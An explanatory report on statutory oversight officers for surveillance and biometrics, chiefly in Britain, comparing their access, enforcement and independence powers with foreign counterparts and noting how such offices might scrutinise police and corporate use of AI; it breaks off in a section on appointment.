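# Statutory oversight officers and the powers needed to scrutinize AI use

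## What a statutory oversight officer is

A statutory oversight officer is an independent official who checks how others use certain powers or technologies, usually ones that work in secret. An act of parliament creates the post and sets its duties. Britain has several such officers. One commissioner oversees how police and intelligence agencies intercept communications, and another oversees how police in England and Wales keep DNA and fingerprints. Scotland has its own biometrics commissioner. Other countries often prefer a committee or board to a single person. All of these are *oversight offices*, a term that includes their staff. The agency, police force or company that an office checks is the *overseen body*.

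Statutory oversight officers exist because people cannot challenge surveillance they don't know about. Someone who doesn't know the police are tapping their phone cannot complain, sue or go to a newspaper, which is how abuses of power are usually caught, so an oversight officer reads the file on their behalf.

### Courts, committees, regulators and auditors

A court rules on a dispute only after someone brings a case, and its orders are binding. This process is poorly suited to secret surveillance because most of the people affected never find out about it, as the Council of Europe's *Democratic and effective oversight of national security services* (2015) points out (the Council is a European human rights organisation, separate from the EU). An oversight officer can open an investigation without a claimant, on suspicion alone, but most such offices can only recommend a remedy, not order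 one.

Unlike appointed officers, members of a parliamentary committee are elected and vote on the agencies' budgets. But they lack time, while an officer with full-time inspectors can read warrants all week. The Council of Europe adds that few committee members know the technology, that many leave before they have learned it, and that a governing majority can steer a committee away from an embarrassing subject. Committees and officers can also work together. After Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance, for example, the Dutch parliament asked the country's expert review committee to look into bulk collection.

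Data protection regulators enforce one general law on everyone who handles personal data, but they often have limited or no power over intelligence services. *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2017), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), counted only seven member states where the regulator had the same powers over intelligence services as over anyone else. In eleven it had none, and in ten its powers were limited. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), does cover the police, and in its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) it insisted that data protection law stay central to the governance of biometrics. Some overlap between the regulator and specialist oversight officers is therefore likely to last.

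An internal auditor may see more than any of these people because the auditor already works inside the organisation. But the auditor reports to the head of the organisation, who can shelve the findings. Internal checks are still useful to an outsider. FRA's *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2023), an update of the earlier study, repeats that study's view that effective oversight requires proper internal control. An officer who can test an agency's own controls has far less to read than one who must start from the raw files.

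### What the offices do

Oversight offices carry out some mixture of four tasks: prior approval, inspection, complaints handling and public reporting. Few do all four.

*Prior approval* means that an action may not begin until the oversight office has agreed to it. In the British form, called the *double lock*, a minister or senior official decides to issue a warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. Prior approval is the strongest power an oversight office can have. It slows action, though the office is not always the cause of the delay. The Home Office (2023), Britain's interior ministry, reviewed the system and traced backlogs of routine warrants to ministers being away for recesses, elections or foreign trips.

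*Inspection* means checking the overseen body's records, systems and staff during or after the event. An inspector who asks for files sees only what the agency hands over. In Norway and the Netherlands, overseers can search the intelligence services' databases themselves, usually from a room on the services' premises. The Council of Europe rates this highly because it makes hiding things harder.

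These two tasks can conflict, because an office that approves an operation may later have to judge it. The Council of Europe, writing about parliamentary committees, warns of a conflict of interest in that position. The Netherlands gave the tasks to two separate bodies, while Britain puts both under one commissioner. The British arrangement also has an advantage, since a judge who hears from the inspectors how past warrants turned out should be better at assessing new applications.

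*Complaints handling* gives people who suspect surveillance a place to complain. An oversight office already knows the agencies and has clearance to read their files, which an ordinary ombudsman often does not. But it may lack the power to provide a remedy. If Sweden's Commission on Security and Integrity Protection finds that a service mishandled someone's data, it must refer compensation to the chancellor of justice and deletion to the data protection authority. Since 1985, Britain has sent complaints to a tribunal rather than to the commissioners.

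*Public reporting* is usually an annual report, which goes to a minister or parliament and then to the public, perhaps with cuts. It is the only part of the officer's work that most citizens could see.

### Access, reporting and independence

The laws behind these offices differ in a great many details. Most of the details that matter concern access, reporting or independence.

An *access right* is a legal power to obtain documents, enter premises, use systems or question people. How much an overseer can see depends largely on who decides what is relevant. In a number of European countries, the law lets the overseer decide, and several offices have made clear that relevant material includes material from foreign partner agencies. If it didn't, an agency could shield a whole operation by running it jointly with an ally. Enforcement powers should be considered alongside access rights, because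 an office that can see a breach may not be able to stop it.

Overseen bodies report to the office, and the office reports to parliament and the public. Under *error reporting*, an overseen body must tell the office about its own breaches. Under the *duty of candour*, it must give the office the full truth, including facts the office did not ask for. For the office's own reports, the main question is who can remove material before parliament and the public receive them.

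An officer's independence depends on who appoints them, who can remove them, and who funds them. In Britain, a ministry called the *sponsor department* commonly supplies the money and staff, and the same ministry may also sign the warrants.

According to the Council of Europe, the European Court of Human Rights has considered several features of the overseer when assessing surveillance regimes, including whether it can read all relevant documents, even classified ones, whether it publishes reports, and whether it can quash a warrant and have the collected material destroyed.

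### How Britain came to have its offices

The first modern British office dates from 1985, the year after the Strasbourg court held in *Malone v. the United Kingdom* that the English law on telephone tapping was too obscure. Under the Interception of Communications Act 1985, the Prime Minister appointed a serving or former senior judge as commissioner to review how ministers issued warrants. Officials, the Post Office and the telephone companies had to give the commissioner any documents the work required. A separate tribunal could cancel a warrant, order the destruction of the material and award compensation. A complainant who lost was told only that nobody had broken the rules, whether there had been a lawful warrant or no warrant at all.

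Further laws followed in 1989, 1994, 1997 and 2000, according to *What happened before the Investigatory Powers Act?* by the present Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). By the 2010s, three offices shared the oversight work. One interception commissioner, in a report from the Interception of Communications Commissioner's Office (IOCCO), described the role as "not to be a champion of the Government or the law" but to oversee how others applied the law. From 2013, IOCCO published its reports in full, with no secret annex.

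Biometrics has a separate history, which starts with two arrests in Sheffield in 2001. Police took DNA samples and fingerprints from a boy, known as S., and from a man named Michael Marper. A court acquitted S., and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper, but the law let the police keep the material indefinitely. On 4 December 2008, a Grand Chamber of seventeen judges at the European Court of Human Rights ruled for both of them in *Case of S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008). They held that the power breached the pair's right to private life because it was "blanket and indiscriminate", as New Law Journal's *Law reports* (2008) reported a week later. The judges worried about stigma because the police were treating people presumed innocent in the same way as convicts. They also noted that no independent person reviewed whether keeping the material was justified.

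Parliament responded with the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012*, which let police keep innocent people's DNA profiles only in certain circumstances and for a limited time. The Council of Europe's *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* notes that this approach follows the Scottish system, which the court had praised. But the new rules had exceptions. Police could ask to keep material from some people they had arrested but never charged, and could keep more on national security grounds. A new Commissioner for the Retention and Use of Biometric Material oversees these exceptions. The Commissioner decides requests to keep material from people who were never charged, and can order the destruction of material kept for national security.

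The same Act set up a Surveillance Camera Commissioner to promote a code of practice for public cameras. Both remits were narrow. Wiles, the second biometrics commissioner, said in a lecture that the job covered only police use of DNA and fingerprints. That left out faces just as software was becoming able to recognise them. Since March 2021 the two posts have been held jointly. William Webster, a professor of public policy, took them on in November 2025 for two years. *New Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner announced* (Jacques, 2025) reports that they had been vacant since August 2024.

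Interception oversight changed after the Snowden disclosures, when three reviews, one of them by the barrister David Anderson, led to the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Act introduced the double lock and replaced the three older offices with a single Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose office opened in September 2017. According to the Home Office, in 2023 the commissioner worked with fifteen other judicial commissioners and oversaw more than 600 public authorities, from the intelligence agencies to local councils and prisons. Unlike the single judge of 1985, who reviewed warrants that ministers had already signed, the judicial commissioners can refuse them.

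The *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020* (2020) gave Scotland its own commissioner. The commissioner reviews law, policy and practice on biometric data, from acquisition to destruction, in the national police service, its supervisory authority and the body that investigates complaints against the police. The commissioner in London still oversees national security material.

In November 2026 the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) announced another merger, in which one new body would take over and enlarge the existing oversight roles. Webster welcomed this in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked what powers and money the new body would really have. The Police Reform Bill, which should specify both, had not reached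 Parliament by mid-November.

### Counterparts abroad

Eighteen of the EU's 27 member states appear in FRA's 2023 list of countries with a specialist body for intelligence oversight. The most useful comparisons with Britain, inside the EU and out, are these:

- **Netherlands:** the Investigatory Powers Commission (TIB) rules in advance on whether a minister's permission is lawful, and the Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) inspects afterwards.
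- **Germany:** the Independent Supervisory Council, a product of a 2021 reform, approves the foreign intelligence service's general surveillance of foreign communications.
- **France:** the National Commission for Control of Intelligence Techniques (CNCTR) gives opinions on planned surveillance. If the Prime Minister wants to override a negative one, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, decides.
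- **Finland:** the Intelligence Ombudsman, who dates from 2019, can halt unlawful surveillance and can even suspend a technique that a court has authorised until the court looks again.
- **Belgium:** the Standing Intelligence Agencies Review Committee has investigators with police powers and doubles as data protection authority for the services.
- **Norway:** parliament appoints the EOS Committee, where former politicians sit beside lawyers.
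- **Sweden:** the Commission on Security and Integrity Protection checks how the services collect and use personal data and takes complaints.
- **United States:** the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, with five seats, reviews federal counter-terrorism programmes.
- **Canada:** the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can follow a national security question across the whole federal government.
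- **Australia and New Zealand:** each has an Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, a single officer with a staff.

### Two different things to watch in AI

"Oversight of AI" can mean two jobs that have less in common than the phrase suggests.

One role is to oversee the state's own use of AI. A police force that runs *live facial recognition*, software that compares the faces of passers-by in live footage with a watchlist, is using a public power. An officer can ask, as with any such power, whether its use was lawful and proportionate and whether anyone kept a record. Under the proposals in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the new British body could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop a force using a technology. AI changes the speed and volume of the activity to be overseen. Anderson (2023), in *Independent review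 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, thought AI could help the intelligence agencies cope with their growing load of data, provided the people who authorise and oversee them could keep up, perhaps by using AI themselves.

The other job is to oversee companies as they build and run *advanced AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them. Here the inspector has no warrant to check the company's conduct against, and the company is not using powers granted by parliament. The company also owns the records, and the main concern may be what the system can do, even before any customer has used it. An inspector would therefore need to assess the system as well as the conduct of the people around it, whereas interception commissioners have never had to assess the telephone itself. Legal reach over private companies is less new, because the Interception of Communications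 Act 1985 already required anyone engaged in running a public telephone network, including private firms, to hand over documents.

The two jobs overlap when a police force buys its software. An officer who has the power to question the force but not the supplier will get incomplete answers.

### What "effective" means

An effective office finds breaches, gets them corrected, deters new ones and informs the public. An office can do one of these well and fail at another. For example, a commissioner might uncover many breaches but be unable to get any corrected, or might get them all corrected without telling the public.

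A statute shows what an oversight office is able to find and correct, but not whether it does. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, said in 2007 that oversight on paper is not enough. The Czech Republic is a later example. Its law provided for an independent control body from 2018, but the conditions for membership were so demanding that the body had still not started work by FRA's 2023 update.

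Official counts of errors, inspections and refusals come closer to showing what happens in practice, but they are hard to interpret. France's CNCTR attributes its low number of negative opinions to the intelligence services' good grasp of the law. That may be true, but a timid commission would also issue few negative opinions.

Case histories in which an agency withheld a document or gave a false assurance are the best evidence of breaches that an office missed. These cases become known only through a lawsuit, a leak or a late confession, so they can't be used to estimate how often offices miss breaches. Field observation compares the official account with what happens in practice, and court rulings can show whether an office accepted something the law forbids.

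Deterrence is hard to measure because a breach that never happened leaves no record. Interviews help a little. People interviewed for FRA's 2017 study suggested that expert oversight bodies had led intelligence services to improve their own safeguards. Vacancies and dismissals may help more, because the overseen body keeps operating while the oversight office does not. This is about as close to an experiment as the subject allows, although governments do not leave posts empty at random.

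Inspections of AI are still few and recent. They mostly provide evidence about whether inspectors can find breaches, and in particular whether they can recognise one at all when given a model and its logs instead of a warrant and a file.

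## What the laws say about access, inspection and enforcement

An oversight office on good terms with the agency it checks seldom needs to quote the statute. The wording matters when the agency refuses a request or answers only part of it, and lawyers have to work out which side must yield. The table below compares what the law provides for each office in such disputes.

Canada's Intelligence Commissioner is a retired judge who approves certain ministerial authorisations for the intelligence agencies, while the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) reviews what the agencies then do. American inspectors general work inside federal departments and agencies, including the CIA, and report to both Congress and the agency head. "None stated" means the provision creating the power does not address the point, though other law, such as the law on staff discipline, may still apply.

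| Office | Who decides what is relevant | Main exclusions | Premises, systems, oaths | Contractors | Can it stop an activity? | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Investigatory Powers Commissioner | The commissioner | Acts a court permits; matters for the ICO | Systems; no stated power of entry or oath | Telecoms and postal firms, and others who must help with warrants | Yes, before most warrants take effect; afterwards it mainly recommends | None stated |
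| UK: biometrics commissioner | The commissioner, in national security cases only | Faces and voices | None stated | No | Can refuse some retention and order some destruction | None stated |
| England and Wales: camera commissioner | No right to documents | Most private operators | None | No | No | None |
| Scotland: biometrics commissioner | The commissioner, within reason | All but three policing bodies | Statements in person; no stated power of entry or oath | No | Can order steps to end a breach of the code | Court order or contempt |
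| Canada: NSIRA | NSIRA | Cabinet confidences | Oaths in complaint cases | Through records a department controls | No | None stated for reviews |
| Canada: Intelligence Commissioner | The minister's file sets the limits | Matters outside the file | Works from the file | No | Yes, beforehand | Can withhold approval |
| Australia: Inspector-General | The inspector-general | Most actions of ministers | Premises and oaths | Yes | No | Criminal offence |
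| Netherlands: CTIVD | The committee | Bodies outside the intelligence laws | Premises, systems and oaths | Yes | In complaint cases, and more widely since 2024 | Police can fetch an absent witness |
| Netherlands: TIB | TIB, working from the application | Conduct after approval | Works from the application | No | Yes, beforehand | Can withhold approval |
| Germany: Independent Supervisory Council | The council | The domestic services | Premises and systems | Mainly the foreign service itself | Yes, before and after | None stated |
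| Norway: EOS Committee | The committee | People not living in Norway, as a rule | Premises and equipment; evidence before a court | Yes, firms that help the services | No | Fine or prison |
| US: inspectors general | The inspector general | Inquiries that certain agency heads block | Agency records; oaths | By subpoena | No | Court order for outsiders; discipline for staff |
| US: privacy board (PCLOB) | The board | Covert action | Records and interviews | Through the attorney general | No | Complaint to the agency head |

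### Deciding what is relevant

Section 235 of Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires officials to give a judicial commissioner overseeing interception any documents and information the commissioner "may require" for the job. The section contains no test of reasonableness and gives ministers no power to certify that a file is too sensitive.

The Scottish biometrics commissioner can issue an *information notice*, a written demand that the recipient is legally bound to answer. The notice must state what the commissioner wants, in what form, by when and why. The commissioner may demand only what the office "reasonably requires", so a reluctant police force can dispute whether a demand meets that test. The force may also withhold anything it could refuse to give a Scottish court, such as confidential legal advice.

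In Canada, by contrast, NSIRA may read the legal advice agencies receive. This can matter because an agency with a doubtful practice has often asked its lawyers about it, and their memo may be the only document that explains why the agency thought it could go ahead.

Under Norwegian law, the EOS Committee decides what it will look at, and its decision binds the services it oversees. An official who objects can have a reasoned protest recorded in the minutes, but the committee still reads the file. It reports the protest to parliament afterwards.

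The biometrics commissioner for England and Wales has the weakest of the British document rights. Section 20 of the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012*, as passed, requires anyone who decides to keep DNA or fingerprints on national security grounds to send the commissioner a copy of the decision, with reasons, within 28 days, and to supply any further documents the commissioner requires. The section provides no matching right for the commissioner's larger task of reviewing how the police keep ordinary DNA profiles and fingerprints, so there the commissioner has to rely on the police being willing to help.

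Offices that only give prior approval can be limited to the information the decision-maker had. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner receives everything the minister had when making the decision, so a fact that officials kept from the minister will not reach the commissioner either. British judicial commissioners, by contrast, can demand more than a warrant application contains, because section 235 covers all their functions, including approving warrants.

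### What the laws leave out

Section 229 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to keep the use of listed powers under review through audit, inspection and investigation. These include interception, obtaining communications data (who contacted whom, and when), "equipment interference" (hacking), the use of informants, and the intelligence services' use of bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of data mostly about people of no intelligence interest.

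A list like this goes out of date and needs additions. In 2022, regulations added oversight of how GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, decides whether to disclose software flaws it has found. In 2024, an amending act added oversight of military surveillance abroad. The Prime Minister can also direct the commissioner to review other intelligence activities. Ministers can alter the commissioner's functions by regulation, except the power to approve or cancel warrants.

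The commissioner reviews the use of intercepted material as well as its collection, so software that sifts intercepted messages falls within the remit. The same software falls outside it when run on ordinary police records, because no listed power produced the data. A police force that openly points facial recognition cameras at a high street is also outside the remit, because it uses none of the listed powers. The section excludes acts that a court has permitted and functions that the Information Commissioner reviews. These exclusions prevent duplication, but neither office reviews the whole of a system that uses both intercepted material and ordinary police records.

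Elsewhere the exclusions more often protect particular people or secrets. NSIRA cannot see cabinet confidences, which are the papers and discussions of ministers meeting as a government. Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security may look into a minister's actions only as far as needed to check the agencies. Norway's committee normally does not review surveillance of non-residents, but it can take up such a case for special reasons.

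The American exclusions go further. Since 2015 the law has barred the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board from information about covert action, secret operations abroad that the government does not intend to acknowledge. The heads of several national security bodies, including the Defense Department and the CIA, can stop an inspector general's inquiry to protect national security. Congress must then be told, which constrains a director who wants to avoid attention but does not keep the inquiry going.

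### Premises, systems and oaths

An inspector with direct access to a system can run a search, read the log of other people's searches, and compare both with the paperwork.

Section 235 requires officials to give access to "apparatus, systems or other facilities" during an inspection. It gives no power to enter premises by force or without warning, or to put a witness on oath. The Scottish commissioner can require a person to attend and make a statement, but the Scottish act also gives no power to put witnesses on oath, and no right to use police databases.

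CTIVD, the Dutch review committee, has the fullest set of powers. It can search the services' data directly, hear witnesses under oath and enter any place except a private home whose occupant objects. If a witness ignores a summons, the committee can have the police bring them in. Australia's inspector-general can also question people under oath and, after telling the head of an agency, enter its premises. This notice makes surprise visits harder, though records of who searched for what are difficult to alter quickly.

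NSIRA has the powers of a superior court to summon witnesses and take sworn evidence, but only when it investigates a complaint. In reviews it starts itself, it relies on its right to documents and explanations. This limit is hard to justify, because people won't complain about a practice they don't know about, even if it affects thousands of them. The agency therefore has its strongest powers only in cases where someone already suspected something.

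People who lie under oath can be prosecuted, but an oath does little when an honest official doesn't know how the system works. With complicated software, that may be the more common problem.

Under Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, judicial commissioners also must not jeopardise an operation or "unduly impede the operational effectiveness" of an intelligence service, police force or government department. This restriction does not apply when they decide whether to approve a warrant or order material destroyed, but it does apply to routine inspections. An agency could therefore argue that a long audit of a busy system would breach the restriction, although "unduly" leaves the commissioner plenty of room to disagree.

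### Contractors and suppliers

Section 235 applies to anyone who holds or has held a post in a public authority, to telecommunications and postal operators, and to people whom the law requires to help carry out warrants. It does not cover a company that only sells analysis software to the police. If the commissioner wants the supplier's own test results, the police force has to get them from the supplier and can hand over only what it receives.

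The Scottish commissioner can issue information notices only to the three policing bodies in the act. NSIRA's right of access is slightly broader because it covers information under a department's control as well as information in the department's possession. This can include a supplier's records, but that depends heavily on how the contract is drafted.

Norwegian law extends the committee's right of inspection to businesses that help the services. In the Netherlands, everyone involved in carrying out the intelligence laws has a duty to answer CTIVD. Australia's inspector-general can send a notice to any person believed to hold relevant information. American inspectors general can send a private company a *subpoena*, a legally enforceable order to produce documents, and go to a federal court if the company refuses. The privacy board must ask the attorney general to issue one on its behalf,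 and the attorney general can refuse.

None of these laws was written to provide powers over companies that use or develop AI in their own right.

### Stopping an activity before it starts

The double lock in section 23 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires a judicial commissioner to review the minister's conclusions about whether an interception warrant is necessary on one of the legal grounds and whether the conduct it allows is proportionate to its aim. A commissioner who refuses to approve the warrant must give the minister written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide, and section 23 provides no further appeal.

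The disputed part of this test requires a judicial commissioner to apply "the same principles as would be applied by a court" on judicial review. In judicial review, a court checks that an official decided lawfully and does not simply substitute its own decision. Under the oldest and most deferential form of review, the court overturns a decision on its merits only if no reasonable official could have made it. A double lock based on that standard would be a weak safeguard, because ministers rarely sign warrants that unreasonable.

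Section 23 also obliges the commissioner to take enough care to meet the Act's general duties on privacy, and courts look harder at decisions that interfere with fundamental rights. IPCO (2018) took this view in an advisory notice on the commissioners' approach, and rejected the old reasonableness test as too weak for an independent safeguard. The notice describes how the present commissioners say they work, but it is only a policy, and a less exacting commissioner could read section 23 differently.

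In an urgent case, the minister can issue the warrant first and tell a commissioner afterwards. The commissioner then has until the end of the third working day to decide whether to approve it. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant lapses and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy the material it collected, although the agency has already seen it by then.

Other countries use different tests. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner decides whether the minister's conclusions were reasonable. In the Netherlands, the TIB decides whether the minister's permission was lawful, and the permission lapses if it was not. In Germany's Independent Supervisory Council (also translated as Independent Control Council), a panel of senior judges examines the foreign intelligence service's surveillance orders. A separate administrative arm inspects the rest of the service's technical surveillance.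 If that arm finds a breach and the service and the chancellor's office won't correct it, the arm can take the dispute to the judges for a binding decision.

This German arrangement fills a gap in the British one. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner can refuse future warrants, which gives an agency that wants one a strong reason to listen. But if an inspection finds bad practice in an activity that needs no warrant, the commissioner has no general power to order the agency to stop.

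### Putting a breach right

After a breach, the British commissioner relies mainly on the person harmed to take legal action. Public authorities, telecoms operators and postal operators must tell the commissioner about any "relevant error" they know of. A relevant error is a public authority's failure to meet a legal requirement, of a kind listed in a code of practice. If an error is serious and disclosure is in the public interest, the commissioner must tell the person affected about the error and their right to go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The commissioner must also give the tribunal any help it requires, including an opinion on the case.

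Victims will be told about few errors. Under section 231 an error is serious only if it caused "significant prejudice or harm", and a breach of the person's human rights is not enough by itself. The commissioner must hear from the authority that made the error before deciding, and may tell the victim only under this section. So if an agency unlawfully reads a person's messages but causes no further harm, that person will usually never know.

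The biometrics commissioner can order the destruction of material held for national security reasons only if the commissioner concludes that keeping it is unnecessary and the police have no other lawful basis for keeping it. If a man's fingerprints are held for national security reasons but he also has a conviction that allows the police to keep them, the commissioner cannot order their destruction, however weak the security case. The commissioner has more power where police arrested someone but never charged them, because the police then need the commissioner's consent to keep the material.

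The surveillance camera commissioner encourages compliance with the camera code, reviews how it works and gives advice, but cannot order anyone to do anything. Listed bodies, mostly local councils and police forces, must "have regard to" the code, which means they must take it into account but may depart from it if they have a reason. Breaking the code does not by itself expose them to legal action, though a court can consider the breach in a case about something else. Bodies that aren't listed, such as shopping centres, don't have to consider the code, even if they have far more cameras than the local police station.

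Scotland's biometrics code is stronger. The policing bodies must comply with it. If the commissioner finds that one has not, the commissioner must publish a report unless the failure is minor, and may issue a *compliance notice* setting out what the body must do and by when. A body that ignores the notice without a reasonable excuse may be referred to the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court. The commissioner can also require a body to reply in writing to an ordinary recommendation with either a plan or reasons for refusing, and must do so when the recommendation concerns biometric technology.

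### The Dutch change of 2024

Until recently, only TIB could block an operation. Except in complaint cases, CTIVD could only send its findings to the minister, who could reject them.

The intelligence services complained that the permission requirement did not suit investigations of foreign hackers. A hacking group may move to a new server within hours, but the permission covers only the old one. The services also had to predict the technical risks of an intrusion before they had seen the target system. In response, a temporary act, in force since July 2024 for up to four years, changed the rules for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes.

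TIB checks less in advance for these investigations. In some circumstances, the services can follow a target to a new device or server without another ruling. In exchange, CTIVD monitors the operation while it runs and can order the services to stop and delete what they have gathered. The act also lets ministers appeal rulings by either body to the Council of State, the highest administrative court.

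Opponents of such a change can fairly point out that an intrusion is over by the time CTIVD sees it, and that some data is useful even if the services hold it for only an hour. But TIB was being asked to approve a forecast, and an inspector who sees what the services did has better information than a commission reading a plan. The same difficulty arises with any software that changes after approval, such as a facial recognition system that its supplier updates.

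How well the bargain works depends on CTIVD's staffing. An overworked TIB delays operations because they need its prior approval, but operations continue even if CTIVD is overworked.

### Refusing to answer

Section 235 imposes strongly worded duties but attaches no penalty for breaching them. Parliament knew how to add one, because the same Act lets the Investigatory Powers Commissioner fine people for certain unlawful interceptions and provides for information notices backed by a penalty in those cases. An official who refused a section 235 request would be breaking the law, and a court could presumably be persuaded to intervene, but the commissioner would have to rely on general public law.

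Under the Scottish act, the commissioner can report the matter to the Court of Session if someone refuses an information notice without a reasonable excuse, or conceals or destroys the information. The court can order the person to comply or treat the refusal as contempt. The commissioner can also go to court in advance if they think a refusal or destruction is likely. Answers compelled by the notice cannot be used against the person in a criminal trial, so a junior officer has less to fear from answering fully.

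Australian and Norwegian law make refusal a crime. Employees who don't cooperate with the CIA's inspector general can lose their jobs, and contractors can lose their contracts, but the drawback is that the CIA's director imposes these penalties. The American privacy board has a weaker power. It can report an unreasonable refusal to the head of the agency concerned, who must then ensure that the board gets access. This is enough when a subordinate is obstructing the board, but not when the refusal came from the agency head.

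A criminal penalty may be less useful to an oversight office than a civil court order to produce a document. The office would have to persuade prosecutors to charge an intelligence officer over a secret file, and the prosecutors would then have to prove the case in public. A civil order is quicker and gets the office the document it wanted.

### The Scottish review of 2026

The Scottish act requires ministers to review the commissioner's functions and to consider which bodies the commissioner should oversee. The Scottish Government's consultation paper, *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner*, took "functions" to mean powers as well as duties, so enforcement was open for discussion.

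The commissioner, Brian Plastow, mainly wanted a wider remit. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Newsletter No.14* (2026) reports that his office asked the review to consider prisons and public safety cameras. William Webster, his counterpart for England and Wales, warned in his *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner review of functions consultation response* (2026) that limited capacity and resources might restrict the Scottish office's oversight. He also questioned whether a duty to "promote" biometrics could undermine its independence. The worry about independence seems overstated, because the text refers to promoting lawful, effective and ethical practice. The worry about resources is harder to dismiss, since the office is small and has to rely on partners for much of its work.

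Ministers published their report on 27 November. They will carry out a scoping exercise on extending the commissioner's oversight to prisons, according to *Extending biometrics oversight to prisons in Scotland would strengthen security, says Commissioner* (O'Sullivan, 2026). They will also seek the UK government's consent to cover the National Crime Agency and the British Transport Police when these operate in Scotland. Ministers will give "further thought" to including other criminal justice bodies and the partnerships that run public cameras.

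Scotland has more than 8,000 prisoners, and no independent office oversees what happens to the fingerprints and photographs that all its jails take. Ministers can add bodies to the commissioner's remit by regulation, without a new act. But a scoping exercise is only a commitment to look into something, and the changes O'Sullivan lists all concern whom the commissioner oversees, not stronger means of inspection or enforcement.

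The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *letter to convenor criminal justice committee june 2026* (2026) described a period with no breaches of the code and thirty-one recommendations for improvement. The office's strongest power, the compliance notice, requires a breach, so on that record there were no grounds to use it.

### Binding orders or recommendations

The case for binding powers is that a recommendation takes effect only if the agency or its minister agrees, so it fails when the office is most needed. A critical report can embarrass an agency into changing course, but an intelligence overseer often can't publish the embarrassing part. The office's existence may also reassure people about a practice it has privately objected to for years.

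Defenders of recommendations have two replies, and they are of different quality.

One argument for relying on persuasion is that staff talk more freely to an inspector who will suggest an improvement than to one who may shut down their project, and an office with few inspectors depends on what staff volunteer. Scotland offers some support for this. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* recorded that Police Scotland had carried out all four recommendations from two 2023 reviews on children and vulnerable adults. Everyone from whom police take biometric data after arrest now gets a leaflet explaining why. Police have also stopped routinely taking such data from arrested children, and now take it in connection with violent or sexual offences, or otherwise by exception. These changes are substantial, but it is less clear that they show persuasion is enough,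 because the police found them acceptable and knew that the commissioner could resort to notices and a court.

The other reply is that a minister answers to parliament for the security services. If an independent officer can order an operation to end and an attack follows, the minister can blame the officer. Voters cannot remove the officer, and cannot fairly remove the minister. This is a serious point about operational decisions, where someone has to weigh a risk to life against a loss of privacy. It is much weaker when the officer has found that the law forbids what the agency is doing, because a minister has no authority to permit that.

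Neither reply is a reason to make access optional. Norway shows that a law can require access without giving the overseer power to issue orders. The EOS Committee cannot give the services orders, but they must open the files it chooses. An agency that disagrees with a recommendation can explain itself to parliament, but if it has withheld the file, parliament has nothing to judge the explanation against.

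A court can also issue the order. The Scottish commissioner has to persuade the Court of Session before anyone faces a penalty, and the police technology watchdog that the Home Office proposed in November 2026 would have to seek an injunction. Going to court takes longer than issuing an order directly, and it costs money that a small office may not have. But it gives the police a hearing before a judge who had no part in the inspection.

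## What the laws say about appointment, money and reporting

Governments often choose the officers who oversee them, pay those officers' staff and control when the findings are published. The table shows how far each law allows this. British statutes give these decisions to "the Secretary of State", who for the offices here is the Home Secretary.

| Office | Who appoints | Term | Early removal | Money and staff |
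|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Prime Minister, on a joint recommendation | Three years, renewable | Vote of both Houses, with narrow exceptions | What the Home Secretary considers necessary |
| UK: biometrics and camera commissioners | Home Secretary | Set by the terms of appointment | Set by the terms of appointment | What the Home Secretary considers necessary |
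| Scotland: biometrics commissioner | The King, on parliament's nomination | Fixed at appointment | Two-thirds vote of parliament | Parliament's corporate body pays |
| Canada: NSIRA | Cabinet, after consulting party leaders | Up to five years, renewable once | Cabinet, for cause | Own budget and secretariat |
| Canada: Intelligence Commissioner | Cabinet, from retired judges | Up to five years, renewable once | Cabinet, for cause | Own budget and office |
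| Australia: Inspector-General | Governor-General, after the opposition leader is consulted | Up to five years, renewable | Misbehaviour or incapacity | Own budget and staff |
| Netherlands: CTIVD and TIB | Government, from parliament's nominees | Six years, renewable once | Grounds fixed in law | Own staff |
| Germany: Independent Supervisory Council | A parliamentary panel elects the judges | Twelve years, not renewable | Grounds fixed in law | Own budget and staff |
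| Norway: EOS Committee | Parliament | Five years, renewable once | Parliament | Parliament pays; own secretariat |
| US: inspectors general | Mostly the President, with Senate consent | No fixed term | President, after 30 days' notice to Congress with reasons | Own budget line and staff |
| US: privacy board (PCLOB) | President, with Senate consent | Six years, renewable | None stated | Own budget and staff |

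### Appointment and removal

Only a serving or former senior judge can become Investigatory Powers Commissioner. Under section 227 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Prime Minister can appoint a candidate only on the joint recommendation of the Lord Chancellor, who is a government minister, and the heads of the judiciary in England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. Any of the three judges can thus block a candidate. The other judicial commissioners need the same recommendation, which the Investigatory Powers Commissioner must also join.

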